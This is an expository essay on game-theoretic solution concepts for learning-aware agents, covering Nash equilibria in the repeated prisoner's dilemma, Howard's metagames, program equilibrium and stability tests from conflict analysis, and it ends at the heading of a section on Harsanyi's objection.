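# Solution concepts for games between learning-aware agents

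## What an equilibrium is meant to do, and why learning players complicate it

In game theory, a solution concept is a rule that identifies which outcomes count as stable or expected in every game of some class. The best known is the Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced in 1950. It consists of a strategy for each player such that no player would gain by changing strategy alone. This definition treats the other players' strategies as fixed, so it fits learning players badly. A program that learns by trial and error changes its behaviour in response to experience, so a second program may choose its current actions to influence what the first one learns. Game theorists and computer scientists have proposed several solution concepts for such players, but they disagree about what "stable" should mean.

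### The prisoner's dilemma

A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. One common version has these payoffs, with Row's first in each cell:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
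| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game. In a single round, it may be one action or a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. A best response is a strategy that earns a player at least as much as any alternative, given the others' strategies.

Suppose Column cooperates with probability q. Row then expects 3q from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + q whatever the value of q, and the same calculation applies to Column. So mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, the only pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. Mutual cooperation Pareto-dominates it, meaning that at least one player does better and nobody does worse (here both get 3 instead of 1). Mutual defection is still an equilibrium because the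 Nash condition considers only changes by one player at a time, and neither player can bring about mutual cooperation alone.

A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to, given that the player responds as well as possible. Row's best reply earns 1 if Column defects and 5 if Column cooperates, so Row's minimax value is 1. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, point out that no equilibrium can give a player a lower average payoff than this, whether the game lasts one round or many.

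### Playing it again and again

In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round, and a strategy is a function from the history of play to the next action. A payoff one round away is worth δ times the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. We can also interpret δ as the probability that there will be another round. Multiplying the discounted total by 1 − δ turns it into an average, so a payoff of 3 in every round averages 3.

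Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against a tit-for-tat player, permanent cooperation averages 3. Permanent defection earns 5 once and 1 ever after, which averages 5 − 4δ, so tit-for-tat deters it when δ is above 1/2. A player can also alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for an average of 5/(1 + δ). This exceeds 3 unless δ is at least 2/3, so two tit-for-tat players are in Nash equilibrium when δ is 2/3 or higher.

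An infinitely repeated game can have many Nash equilibria. By the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than their minimax value can be achieved in some Nash equilibrium. In Fudenberg and Maskin's version of the classical proof, the players follow a plan that produces those payoffs, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold that player to the minimax value forever. When the discount factor δ is close to 1, the one-off gain from departing is smaller than the loss that follows.

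Such a threat is credible in the prisoner's dilemma because the punishment, mutual defection, is already an equilibrium of the single round. Manea (2016) notes in *Repeated Games* that every payoff combination in the theorem's range then also meets the stricter requirement of subgame perfection, under which no player would gain by departing from the plan at any point, even after someone has broken it.

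The theorem covers unfair arrangements as well as fair ones. For example, Column could cooperate in every round while Row defects in every second round, with permanent mutual defection if either breaks the pattern. Over each two-round cycle, Row averages 4 and Column 1.5. At δ = 0.9, Column's best time to deviate is a round in which Row cooperates. Deviating then gives Column a discounted average of 1.4, compared with about 1.58 for complying, so Column complies.

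### Three jobs for one concept

People use equilibria to describe a condition in which no player gains by deviating, to predict where some process of play ends up, or to advise a player what to do. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) complained that research on learning in games conflated such purposes, and they distinguished five research agendas. Three correspond to the purposes above. The other two are to compute equilibria through learning and to design teams of controllers that share a goal.

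Their own example shows how far apart the answers can be:

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down gives Row a higher payoff than Up in either column. Column's best reply to Down is Left, so the only Nash equilibrium is Down and Left, which gives Row 2 and Column 1. Suppose the game is repeated and Column always plays the best reply to Row's previous action. If Row switches to Up and stays there, Row gets 1 for one round. Column then moves to Right, and in every later round Row gets 3 and Column gets 2. Row loses one unit once and gains one unit in every later round, so Row benefits from switching for any discount factor δ above 1/2.

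Neither player can still gain in a single round by deviating alone from Down and Left. But the pair is poor advice for Row, and its accuracy as a prediction depends on whether Row sees what Column is doing. Shoham and colleagues concluded that learning cannot be separated from teaching when several agents learn at once.

The history of the prisoner's dilemma has similar gaps. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times. When both players know which round is last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. The equilibrium is therefore to defect in every round, but the colleagues didn't play that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) records Nash's reply that one should not expect people to reason backwards through a hundred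 moves. Nash was defending the equilibrium condition while giving up the claim that it predicts how people play.

Whether a strategy is good advice depends on the strategies the other players use. Tit-for-tat won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, but it finished fourteenth out of fifty in the closest replication, some twenty years later. Its rank changed because the other entrants were different, which has nothing to do with whether tit-for-tat is in equilibrium with itself.

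Economists and computer scientists also rank the purposes of an equilibrium differently. In *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2007) replied to Shoham and colleagues that prediction comes first. They wanted to know when play should be expected to resemble an equilibrium, which equilibrium it would resemble, and what happens if play never settles. They also objected to Shoham and colleagues' observation that winners of rock-paper-scissors championships never play the equilibrium strategy of choosing each throw a third of the time. Fudenberg and Levine answered that somebody has to win, and that the proper test is whether the whole population of players looks like an equilibrium, meaning that no strategy would beat it on average. A population can pass this test even if none of its players randomises.

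### Players that learn, and players that know it

A naive learner improves its own payoff while treating the other players as part of a fixed environment. Most learning algorithms started out this way because their designers built them for a single agent in a world that does not adapt. When two naive learners play each other, each one's environment changes as the other learns, and in the prisoner's dilemma they tend to end up in mutual defection.

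A learning-aware agent takes into account how its behaviour changes what the others learn. In the example above, Row is learning-aware if it plays Up in order to get Column to learn to play Right. Choosing behaviour to influence what others learn is called opponent shaping. Some shaping methods calculate the opponent's next update, while others learn from experience how opponents react. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies this distinction to agents built on large language models. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that agents trained with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), an early method that calculates the opponent's update, arrived at tit-for-tat without anyone programming it in.

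Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, show that the problem facing a single shaper among naive learners reduces to ordinary single-agent optimisation, a hard but familiar problem, with the others' learning treated as part of the environment. The reduction requires the others' learning rules to stay constant. Under mutual shaping, where every player tries to shape the others at once, those rules may change, so the shaper again faces a moving target, now at the level of learning rules.

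### What "holding the others fixed" could mean

We test whether an outcome is stable by letting one player deviate while holding the others fixed. If the others are learners, a deviation changes what they do later, so it is no longer obvious what to hold fixed. It could be their actions, their learning rules or their beliefs.

Two small cases at δ = 0.9 show that the choice matters. In one, two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round. In the other, two suspicious tit-for-tat players each open with defection and then copy the other's last move, so they defect forever, and each believes the other would defect no matter what. Shoham and colleagues remark that most strategies in a repeated game embody some sort of learning rule, and these copying strategies are among the simplest.

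| What stays fixed | Two tit-for-tat players | Two suspicious copiers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The other's actions | Defecting gains 2 in every round | No gain from deviating |
| The other's learning rule | No gain from deviating | Cooperating raises the average from 1 to 2.7 |
| The player's belief about the other | No gain, if each expects retaliation | No gain from deviating |

The top row is the comparison used to calculate regret, a standard measure in learning theory. Regret is how much better the best single action would have done against the moves the opponent actually made. Because the comparison holds those moves fixed, defecting always looks better in the prisoner's dilemma, and Shoham and colleagues criticise the measure for ruling out cooperation in this way.

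With the learning rule held fixed, the suspicious pair is no longer in equilibrium. A player who switched to steady cooperation would get 0 once and then 3 in every round, because the other would copy. This reading amounts to Nash equilibrium in a larger game whose strategies are rules for responding. Nigel Howard explored a related idea in his theory of metagames, where a strategy may be a function of the other player's strategy. Fudenberg and Levine object to using equilibrium among learning rules as a prediction. They argue that the theory of learning is supposed to explain why play would come to look like an equilibrium, so assuming that the rules begin in one begs the question. This objection is strong against rules that arise separately, but has less force when a designer picks the rule knowing what the other designers have picked.

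Fixed beliefs again sustain the suspicious pair's behavior. Each player is wrong about the other, but neither ever cooperates, so neither sees anything that would correct the mistake. Fudenberg and Levine mention self-confirming equilibrium as the concept for such situations. In a self-confirming equilibrium, players must be right about what they observe during play but may be badly wrong about the rest.

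The ambiguity matters most when a small number of agents meet repeatedly. Fudenberg and Levine point out that in a large population with random, anonymous matching, what a player teaches today's partner is unlikely to affect that player for a long time. Unless players are extremely patient, responding to current behaviour is then close to optimal, and it hardly matters whether one holds actions or rules fixed.

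### Four tests

A solution concept for learning players has to face four questions, and Nash equilibrium gives a baseline for each.

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, provided players can use mixed strategies. This condition matters for learners, which can often represent or reach only some of the possible strategies. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) gives examples in which such limits leave a game with no equilibrium. A simple case is rock-paper-scissors between players who cannot randomise, because for any pair of throws at least one player would do better by switching.

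In a Nash equilibrium, by definition, no player gains by deviating alone while the others' strategies stay fixed. For any other solution concept, saying whether a player gains by deviating means little unless one also specifies what stays fixed, which deviations the player can make, and whether the other players may respond.

The usual defence of Nash equilibrium is that players will eventually learn to reach it. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, proved that for some games no deterministic, memoryless way of adjusting strategies converges to the equilibria from every starting point. According to *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), the theorem rules out convergence only under the most demanding of several definitions, and under weaker ones convergent dynamics do exist, though they are computationally intractable.

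A solution concept should rule out enough outcomes to make a useful prediction. The single-round prisoner's dilemma has one Nash equilibrium, but when patient players repeat the game, either player's average payoff in equilibrium can be anything above 1 and below 4⅓. Meulemans and colleagues call the resulting difficulty equilibrium selection. Permanent defection and mutual tit-for-tat are both equilibria, so a learning system that converges to an equilibrium may have converged to the worst one. Stricter definitions allow fewer equilibria but may leave some games with no solution.

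## Howard's metagames: strategies that respond to strategies

Tit-for-tat responds to what the other player has already done, so it needs more than one round. Nigel Howard worked out what happens in a single round if a player can respond to the other player's strategy. He published the idea in 1966 and developed it in a book, *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971), as part of an attempt to rebuild game theory using only each player's ranking of the outcomes instead of numerical payoffs. He applied the theory to conflicts such as the Vietnam War.

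### Building the metagame

*'General' Metagames* (Howard, 1974) starts from an ordinary game G and one of its players, k. The first-level metagame, written kG, is the game that results if k chooses a strategy knowing everyone else's strategies. *The Theory of Conflict Analysis* (Ille, 2013) formalizes this by replacing k's strategies with a set of functions called metastrategies. Each metastrategy assigns one of k's original strategies to each combination of strategies the other players might choose. The other players keep their original strategies. Since kG is itself a game, one can apply the same step to it again.

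In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose Column is the first player to get metastrategies. Row has two actions, so Column has four possible policies: always cooperate, copy Row's action, do the opposite, or always defect. Row can still only cooperate or defect.

| | Always cooperate | Copy | Opposite | Always defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

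The only equilibrium is for Row to defect and Column to always defect. If Row cooperates and Column copies Row's move, Row would lose by defecting, because Column would defect too and Row would get 1. But Column can get 5 by switching to always defecting, so this pair is not an equilibrium.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a prisoner's dilemma where the players take turns has exactly this table. David Hume's example was two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer who gets help today has no reason to return it tomorrow, so neither helps and both lose their harvests.

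Now let Row respond to Column's policy. Row needs an action for each of four policies, which gives 2⁴ = 16 metastrategies. We can write each one as four letters, in the order of the columns above. DCDD, for example, cooperates with a copier and defects against everyone else. These three of the sixteen matter most:

| | Always cooperate | Copy | Opposite | Always defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
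| CCDD | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| DCDD | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| DDDD | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has three equilibria. In two of them, Column plays Copy and Row plays CCDD or DCDD, so both players cooperate and get 3. Row would get only 1 by defecting, because Column would copy it. Column would get 1 by always defecting and 0 by doing the opposite of Row's move. Always cooperating would get it 3 against CCDD and 0 against DCDD, so neither player gains by switching. In the third equilibrium, Row plays DDDD and Column always defects. Row would get 0 by cooperating, and Column can get no more than 1 from any policy against DDDD.

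There are no others, as we can see by checking each of Column's options. If Column always cooperates or does the opposite, Row's best reply is to defect, which leaves Column with 0 when always defecting would earn it at least 1. If Column copies, Row's best reply is to cooperate, and Column will keep copying only if Row would defect against Opposite and Always defect, since otherwise switching to one of those would earn it 5. That leaves CCDD and DCDD. If Column always defects, it will keep defecting only if Row would defect against everything.

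There is even an argument for expecting the cooperative result. DCDD is a best reply to all four of Column's policies, so Row can safely choose it, and a Column that expects DCDD does best by copying Row's move.

Howard allowed only definite responses. *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) restates his construction with probabilistic responses, so each entry in the table becomes an average.

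### Metarational outcomes and the characterisation theorem

Each combination of metastrategies produces a pair of ordinary actions. For instance, DCDD against Copy produces mutual cooperation. An outcome of the original game is metarational for a player if, in some metagame, a combination of metastrategies produces that outcome and the player could not gain by changing only its own metastrategy. If no player could gain by such a change to the same combination, the outcome is a metaequilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both metaequilibria, but only mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium.

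Applying the definition directly looks hopeless, because one can always add another level. At the third level Column would choose one of its four policies for each of Row's sixteen metastrategies, which makes 4¹⁶ functions, or about 4.3 billion. Howard's characterisation theorem, as Ille explains, replaces this endless tree with a short test on the original game. When Column reacts to Row's actions and Row reacts to Column's policies, the test comes to this:

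- An outcome is metarational for Row unless Row has an action that guarantees something better, whatever Column does.
- An outcome is metarational for Column if Row has a single action that leaves Column no better off, whatever Column does.

Conflict analysts later turned these two conditions into tests on states, called general and symmetric metarationality. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects is guaranteed at least 1 and limits the other player to at most 1. So the only outcomes that fail the tests are those in which one player cooperates alone and gets 0.

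According to Bell (1972), in *The Cybernetics of nonzero sum games*, Howard also proved that no new equilibrium outcomes appear once each player has had one turn at receiving metastrategies. We can check this by hand for the prisoner's dilemma. At any level, a player can guarantee itself at least 1 by always defecting, so no equilibrium can leave either player with 0. This rules out both outcomes in which only one player defects. The other two outcomes remain equilibrium outcomes at every higher level, because a player who receives new metastrategies can always choose one that ignores the new information and plays as before.

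The reason is similar in other games. An extra level could make a new outcome stable only if it let a player punish a deviation that previously went unpunished. But once Column can answer each of Row's actions separately, it can already choose the answer that is worst for Row. Seeing more of Row's reasoning doesn't let Column punish Row more harshly, and the same limit applies to Row's ability to punish Column.

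With two players, two levels of anticipation therefore produce every stable outcome that any number of levels would, so further reasoning of the form "I think that you think that I think" adds no new ones. This result does not establish how the players should complete the reasoning or which of the stable outcomes they should expect.

### Who reacts to whom

Two players cannot both wait to see what the other has chosen. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Row resolves to do the same as Column while Column resolves to do the opposite of Row, so no pair of actions satisfies both resolutions. If each player resolves to imitate the other, two pairs satisfy both, and their resolutions don't determine which one they play. Howard avoided the problem by having each metastrategy respond only to strategies of the level below.

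R. J. Harris objected that this changes the game. In the original story each prisoner can confess or stay silent, and conditional answers need a referee to work out what they imply. Anatol Rapoport, who had championed Howard's solution in his 1967 article "Escape from Paradox", replied that a referee always has to work out what the players' strategies imply, so this was nothing new. An ordinary plan for playing chess is also conditional on moves the opponent hasn't made yet. Bell sided with Harris. He imagined the district attorney asking a prisoner to confess, hearing that it depended on what the other prisoner would do if this one confessed, and having to walk next door to find out.

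Harris and Bell seem right about the original story. The metagame is a different game, and it can actually be played only if someone goes first. For example, Column could bind itself to a policy, Row would read the policy and act, and Column would then do whatever the policy required. So Howard's result applies to players who can make their policies both visible and binding, and has very little bearing on prisoners in separate cells.

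Who has which role also matters. Bell noted that a symmetrical game had become one in which one player has four choices and the other sixteen, and he would rather have the sixteen. If Row plays DCDD and Column mistakenly always cooperates, Column gets 0 and Row gets 5. If Column copies Row and Row makes a mistake, both get 1. Howard's analysis of the Vietnam War required one side to adopt tit-for-tat and the other to respond suitably, but it didn't specify which side was which. Bell thought the two sides in a real negotiation might be fighting over who gets which role.

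In some games, the order in which players get metastrategies decides who wins. One example is matching pennies, where Row wins if two coins show the same face and Column wins if they differ. Whichever player gets metastrategies first can always answer the other's choice with the winning face, and so wins in every equilibrium, even after the other player gets metastrategies too. Any finite two-player metagame of this kind has an equilibrium without randomising, because the first level amounts to one player moving and the other answering. But Bell describes the solution as the outcomes that are equilibrium outcomes under both orders, and matching pennies has none.

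### Why carry out the policy?

Robinson (1975), in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma*, argued that metagames do not resolve the paradox. A player who convinces the other to cooperate, by a metagame or in any other way, does better by defecting. Both players know this, so they face the original dilemma again.

Robinson's objection seems to contradict the table, where Column loses by abandoning Copy. In the metagame, Row's metastrategy stays fixed, so Row notices that Column has changed its policy and defects. In Robinson's version, Row's decision to cooperate is already fixed when Column breaks its word. Robinson is right if a policy is only an intention. If something forces Column to carry out its policy, the objection fails, but cooperation then depends largely on that enforcement, whereas Howard's solution seemed to derive it from logic alone.

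The same gap in Howard's definition allows threats that a player would not want to carry out, so adding one sufficiently terrible option to a game can stop the theory from ruling out any outcome. *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, a forum post, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which either player can also set off a nuclear weapon, by far the worst result for both. One strategy it considers is to defect if the other player cooperates and to fire if the other player defects. Suppose firing gives each player −100, and Column adopts this strategy. Row's best reply is to cooperate and get 0, while Column gets 5, and this is an equilibrium at the first level. At the second level, all nine outcomes are metaequilibria, because the threat of −100 could deter either player from anything.

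### Advice or prediction

Rapoport's enthusiasm suggested that Howard had shown why rational players should cooperate. But Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma: The solution by general metagames*, called the solution descriptive, not normative. It showed that cooperation is an equilibrium of a fuller version of the metagame.

That modesty protects the theory from the complaint that it gives unsafe advice, but the theory then needs evidence about what people do. Bell saw no clear sign that it described anything, though he thought it might make a good normative theory for players who know their roles. In the experiments he collected, people typically cooperated 20 to 40 per cent of the time over the first forty or so rounds with some payoff tables, and 50 to 60 per cent with others. All the tables ranked the outcomes in the same order, and Howard's theory uses only that ranking, so it can't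 account for the difference. This evidence is somewhat weakened because the games were repeated, while Howard's argument concerns a single round.

### Programs that read each other

Conditional strategies make much more sense when the players are computer programs. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, J. V. Howard (1988; a different Howard) imagined a tournament in which each program receives its opponent's code before choosing. If both programs simulate each other to predict the other's choice, neither ever finishes. Howard avoided this problem with a program called MIRROR, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1 each, and when only one program defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. In a tournament between five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect, each MIRROR scored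 13 and each defector 9.

A pair of programs that are best replies to each other under these rules is now called a program equilibrium. Two copies of MIRROR qualify, and Robinson's worry about broken promises no longer applies because the code is what runs. The arrangement is brittle, though, because an extra space in one line can stop two otherwise identical programs from matching. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) relaxes the requirement of identical code by letting players observe only a measure of how different their policies are. With a suitable measure, any outcome that gives both players more than their minimax payoffs can occur in equilibrium. This allows cooperation, but it leaves nearly as wide a choice of outcomes as the folk theorem does.

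J. V. Howard also found a natural way to decide which program reacts to the other. A program on a fast computer can simulate one on a slow computer and then copy its move. This is Nigel Howard's Copy policy, and the slower program's best reply is to cooperate.

### What a metastrategy leaves out

Learning players take time to respond to each other, unlike the players in Howard's metagame. There, Row responds to a change in Column's policy before Column can profit from it, so cooperation is stable however impatient the players are. Tit-for-tat also responds with a delay, which lets a defector keep the first round's gain, so cooperation between two tit-for-tat players is stable only if they are patient.

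Learners also have to infer the other player's policy from its actions. As long as Row cooperates, a Column that copies Row's move behaves exactly like one that always cooperates. DCDD responds differently to these two policies, so Row would have to defect at least once to find out which it was facing. To play CCDD, Row only needs to know how Column responds to cooperation.

Learners also make mistakes, like the two suspicious copiers who mistook each other for permanent defectors. A learner might discover the error by cooperating in the next round, but a metastrategy has no next round and no rule for revising beliefs about what the other player is doing.

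## Stability against moves and countermoves in conflict analysis

Analysts who built on Howard's metagames kept his idea that a threatened response can make an outcome stable, but modelled the response as a move that one party makes after another party has moved. Fraser and Hipel began this work, known as conflict analysis, in 1979. Kilgour, Hipel and Fang generalised it into the graph model for conflict resolution in 1987. In *Non-Cooperative Stability Definitions for Strategic Analysis of Generic Water Resources Conflicts* (2011), Madani and Hipel trace both methods to Howard's 1971 book. Like Howard's metagames, both use only each player's ranking of the outcomes.

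### States and moves

A graph model consists of the players, the possible states of the conflict, the moves each player controls, and each player's ranking of the states. *Fuzzy Preferences in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (Bashar, 2012) applies the model to a dispute that began in 1989, when Ontario's environment ministry found a carcinogen in the groundwater at Elmira. The players are the ministry, the local government and Uniroyal, a chemical company. Uniroyal can drag out its appeal against a clean-up order, accept the order, or abandon its Elmira operation. A state is any feasible combination of the players' choices.

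A move changes one player's choices and so takes the conflict from one state to another. Some moves are irreversible, and there is no set order of play. A unilateral improvement is a move to a state the mover strictly prefers to the previous one.

The running prisoner's dilemma has four states: CC, CD, DC and DD, with Row's action listed first. Row can move between CC and DC, and between CD and DD. From CC, Row's only unilateral improvement is to DC, which raises its payoff from 3 to 5.

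### Four tests of a state

Suppose the conflict is in state s and Row is considering whether to leave. A sanction is a countermove by Column, after Row's improvement, to a state that Row likes no better than s. With two players, the four basic tests are:

- Nash stability: Row has no unilateral improvement from s.
- General metarationality: Column has a sanction against every unilateral improvement Row could make from s.
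- Symmetric metarationality: Column has a sanction against every such improvement, and Row cannot escape it by moving again to a state it prefers to s.
- Sequential stability: Column has a sanction against every such improvement, and the sanction is itself a unilateral improvement for Column.

A state is an equilibrium under one of these tests if it passes for both players. With more than two players, the sanction can be a series of moves by the others, as long as nobody moves twice in a row.

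A Nash stable state passes all four tests because there is no improvement for opponents to punish. Symmetric metarationality and sequential stability each add a condition to general metarationality, so any state that passes either is also general metarational. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) verifies these inclusions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

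### The prisoner's dilemma and Chicken

Mutual cooperation fails Nash stability but passes the other three tests. If Row defects, Column can defect too, which leaves Row with 1 instead of the original 3. Row cannot improve on this, because its only further move is back to cooperation, which would give it 0. Defecting also raises Column's own payoff from 0 to 1.

If Row cooperates alone, it gets 0 and can improve to 1 by defecting. Column's only countermove is to cooperate, which would give Row 5, so nothing deters Row.

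In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Only the order of these payoffs matters:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Row goes straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Chicken is easier to analyze here as a standoff in which going straight means refusing to concede, since moves and countermoves make little sense after a car crash. If both players swerve, Row can improve from 3 to 4 by going straight. Column can punish this by also going straight, which leaves Row with 1, and Row can then get only 2 by swerving again. Mutual swerving therefore passes both metarationality tests. It fails sequential stability because the punishment also lowers Column's own payoff from 2 to 1.

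| State | Nash | General metarational | Symmetric metarational | Sequential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma: both cooperate | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Prisoner's dilemma: one defects | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Prisoner's dilemma: both defect | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Chicken: both swerve | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Chicken: one swerves | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
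| Chicken: neither swerves | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Sequential stability also rules out the nuclear threat that let Howard's theory stabilise any outcome, because firing never improves a player's position. But it checks the credibility of only one countermove. In matching pennies, the loser can switch faces and win, the other player can switch and win back, and the original loser can then switch again. Each countermove benefits the player who makes it, so all four states are sequentially stable. None is symmetric metarational for both players, because the loser can always escape the sanction. *Classifying Limited-Move Stability Cycles in 2 × 2 Games* (Rêgo, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter test, symmetric sequential stability, under which a sanction must be both credible and inescapable. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also passes this test.

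Some games, such as matching pennies, have no symmetric metarational equilibrium. But every finite two-player game has a general metarational equilibrium if the players' rankings are consistent and they can switch freely between actions. One such equilibrium occurs when both players choose the action whose worst result is best for them. If Row then switches, the worst result of its new action is no better than the result it already had, so Column can always punish any improvement Row makes.

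### Looking further ahead

Limited-move stability lets the analyst choose the horizon h, the largest number of moves a player considers. G(h, i, s) is the state in which player i expects the conflict to end if i has the first turn at s. When h is 0, this is s. Otherwise, i considers each state t it could move to and works out G(h − 1, j, t), the state in which the conflict would end if the other player, j, had the next turn with one fewer move left. If i prefers the best of these final states to s, it makes the move that leads there, and otherwise it stays. State s is stable for i at horizon h if i stays.

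A horizon of one gives Nash stability. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria at every horizon from two upwards. Chicken is much less settled:

| Horizon | Equilibria in Chicken |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | The two states in which one player swerves |
| 2 | None |
| 3 or more | Both swerve |

Suppose Row has swerved and Column has not. If Row looks two moves ahead, it will go straight, expecting Column to give way and leave it with 4, so neither equilibrium in which only one player swerves is stable. Mutual swerving isn't stable either, because Row expects Column to accept 2 if Row goes straight. If Row looks three moves ahead, it expects Column to go straight in reply and Row itself to back down and end with 2, so it stays at 3. Giving both players one more move of foresight thus removes every equilibrium, and giving them another makes mutual swerving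 stable, although it was unstable at the start.

Non-myopic stability is the limit as the horizon grows without bound. Rêgo and colleagues analyzed all 78 distinct two-by-two games in which neither player is indifferent between any two outcomes, and found that as the horizon grows, the players' expectations eventually repeat in cycles of length 1, 2 or 4. In a cycle of length 2, what a player expects depends on whether it looks an odd or an even number of moves ahead, no matter how far ahead it looks. Madani and Hipel stop the analysis once the moves return to the starting state, so four moves are enough in a two-by-two game. They doubt that longer horizons are much use in practice, citing experiments in which people rarely thought more than a few moves ahead. Theories of farsighted stability, such as the largest consistent set, do not use a fixed horizon.

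### Do the tests predict real conflicts?

Madani and Hipel write that these tests have reliably predicted how historical water and environmental disputes ended, but most of the evidence is retrospective. In *Conflicting Attitudes in Environmental Management and Brownfield Redevelopment*, Walker (2012) mentions applications to the War of 1812 and the Garrison Diversion Unit, an American water project. An analyst who knows how a dispute ended can hardly avoid letting the outcome influence the choice of players, options and rankings. Madani and Hipel also recommend trying several stability tests when little is known about the players. This is sensible advice for a mediator, but in a retrospective study it creates more chances to match the known outcome.

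Fraser and Hipel maintained that conflict analysis could usefully forecast any type of conflict. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, the forecasting researcher Kesten Green (2002) ran a blind test of game theorists' forecasts. Green gave participants descriptions of six real conflicts, including a nurses' strike and a pay dispute in American football, and a list of possible decisions for each. Twenty-one game theorists and a group of novices using their own judgement chose the decision they thought most likely. Other participants, mostly students, role-played the disputes, and Green treated the decisions they reached as forecasts. The game theorists were right 37 per cent of the time, the novices 28 per cent and the role-players 64 per cent. Choosing at random would have scored 27 per cent.

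The game theorists owed their lead over the novices to a single case, about the board of a drug company, which 84 per cent of them got right. No opposing party took part in it. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, left that case out and added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had previously chosen to forecast. The results across eight conflicts were:

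| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game theorists | 101 | 31% |
| Novices' own judgement | 354 | 31% |
| Role-play | 105 | 62% |
| Choosing at random | – | 28% |

Role-play was the most accurate method in all eight conflicts. The game theorists did best on a 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, where 75 per cent of their forecasts were right, compared with 90 per cent for role-play. None of their seven forecasts of a telecommunications takeover was right. Experience didn't improve their accuracy. Those with less than five years in the field were right 38 per cent of the time, and the rest 29 per cent.

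This is strong evidence against relying on a game theorist's opinion, but much weaker evidence against the graph model. Green found no sign that the game theorists had built formal models. In the 2002 study, five economics students rated how far each forecaster's explanation reflected the use of game theory, and the average rating was 2.2 out of 10. Forecasts that scored 3 or more were right 42 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the lists of possible decisions were written after the conflicts had ended, so all the forecasters had help that they would lack in a live dispute. To test conflict analysis itself, analysts would have to commit to the states, rankings and stability test before anyone knew the outcome.

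### What the tests leave out for learners

The sanction tests compare only the state a player leaves with the state in which the conflict ends. A learner in a repeated game also receives a payoff in every round, so an impatient learner can gain by defecting even if its partner will retaliate forever. Mutual cooperation still passes all three sanction tests in that case, so the tests suit patient players or disputes in which only the final state matters.

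Each test also fixes how far a player looks ahead: one move for Nash stability, two for general metarationality and sequential stability, three for symmetric metarationality, and h for limited-move stability. None of them describes a learner whose foresight changes, such as an agent that at first considers only its immediate payoff but comes to expect retaliation after suffering it a few times. The tests also differ in what a player has to know. The two metarationality tests require only the player's own ranking and a list of the possible moves. Sequential stability and limited-move stability with longer horizons also require the other player's ranking, which a learner might have to infer from behaviour.

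None of the tests covers how play reaches a stable state. Graph-model analysts study this separately through status quo analysis, which Xu (2009), in *Matrix Representations and Extension of the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution*, describes as finding out whether and how an equilibrium can be reached from the starting point. In the prisoner's dilemma, every sequence of unilateral improvements ends in mutual defection. A single move leads to mutual cooperation only if a lone defector gives up a payoff of 5 for 3. Xu describes a further step, coalition analysis, that allows joint moves, such as going straight from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Learners that adjust separately cannot make joint moves, so even if the threat of retaliation could keep them cooperating, they would need some other reason to start.

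## Farsighted stability and the largest consistent set

Conflict analysts usually decide in advance how many moves ahead a player looks. Economists who study coalitions, which are groups of players who can act together, developed theories of farsighted stability that set no such limit. In these theories, a player compares the present state with the state in which the chain of moves and countermoves will end.

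### Harsanyi's objection

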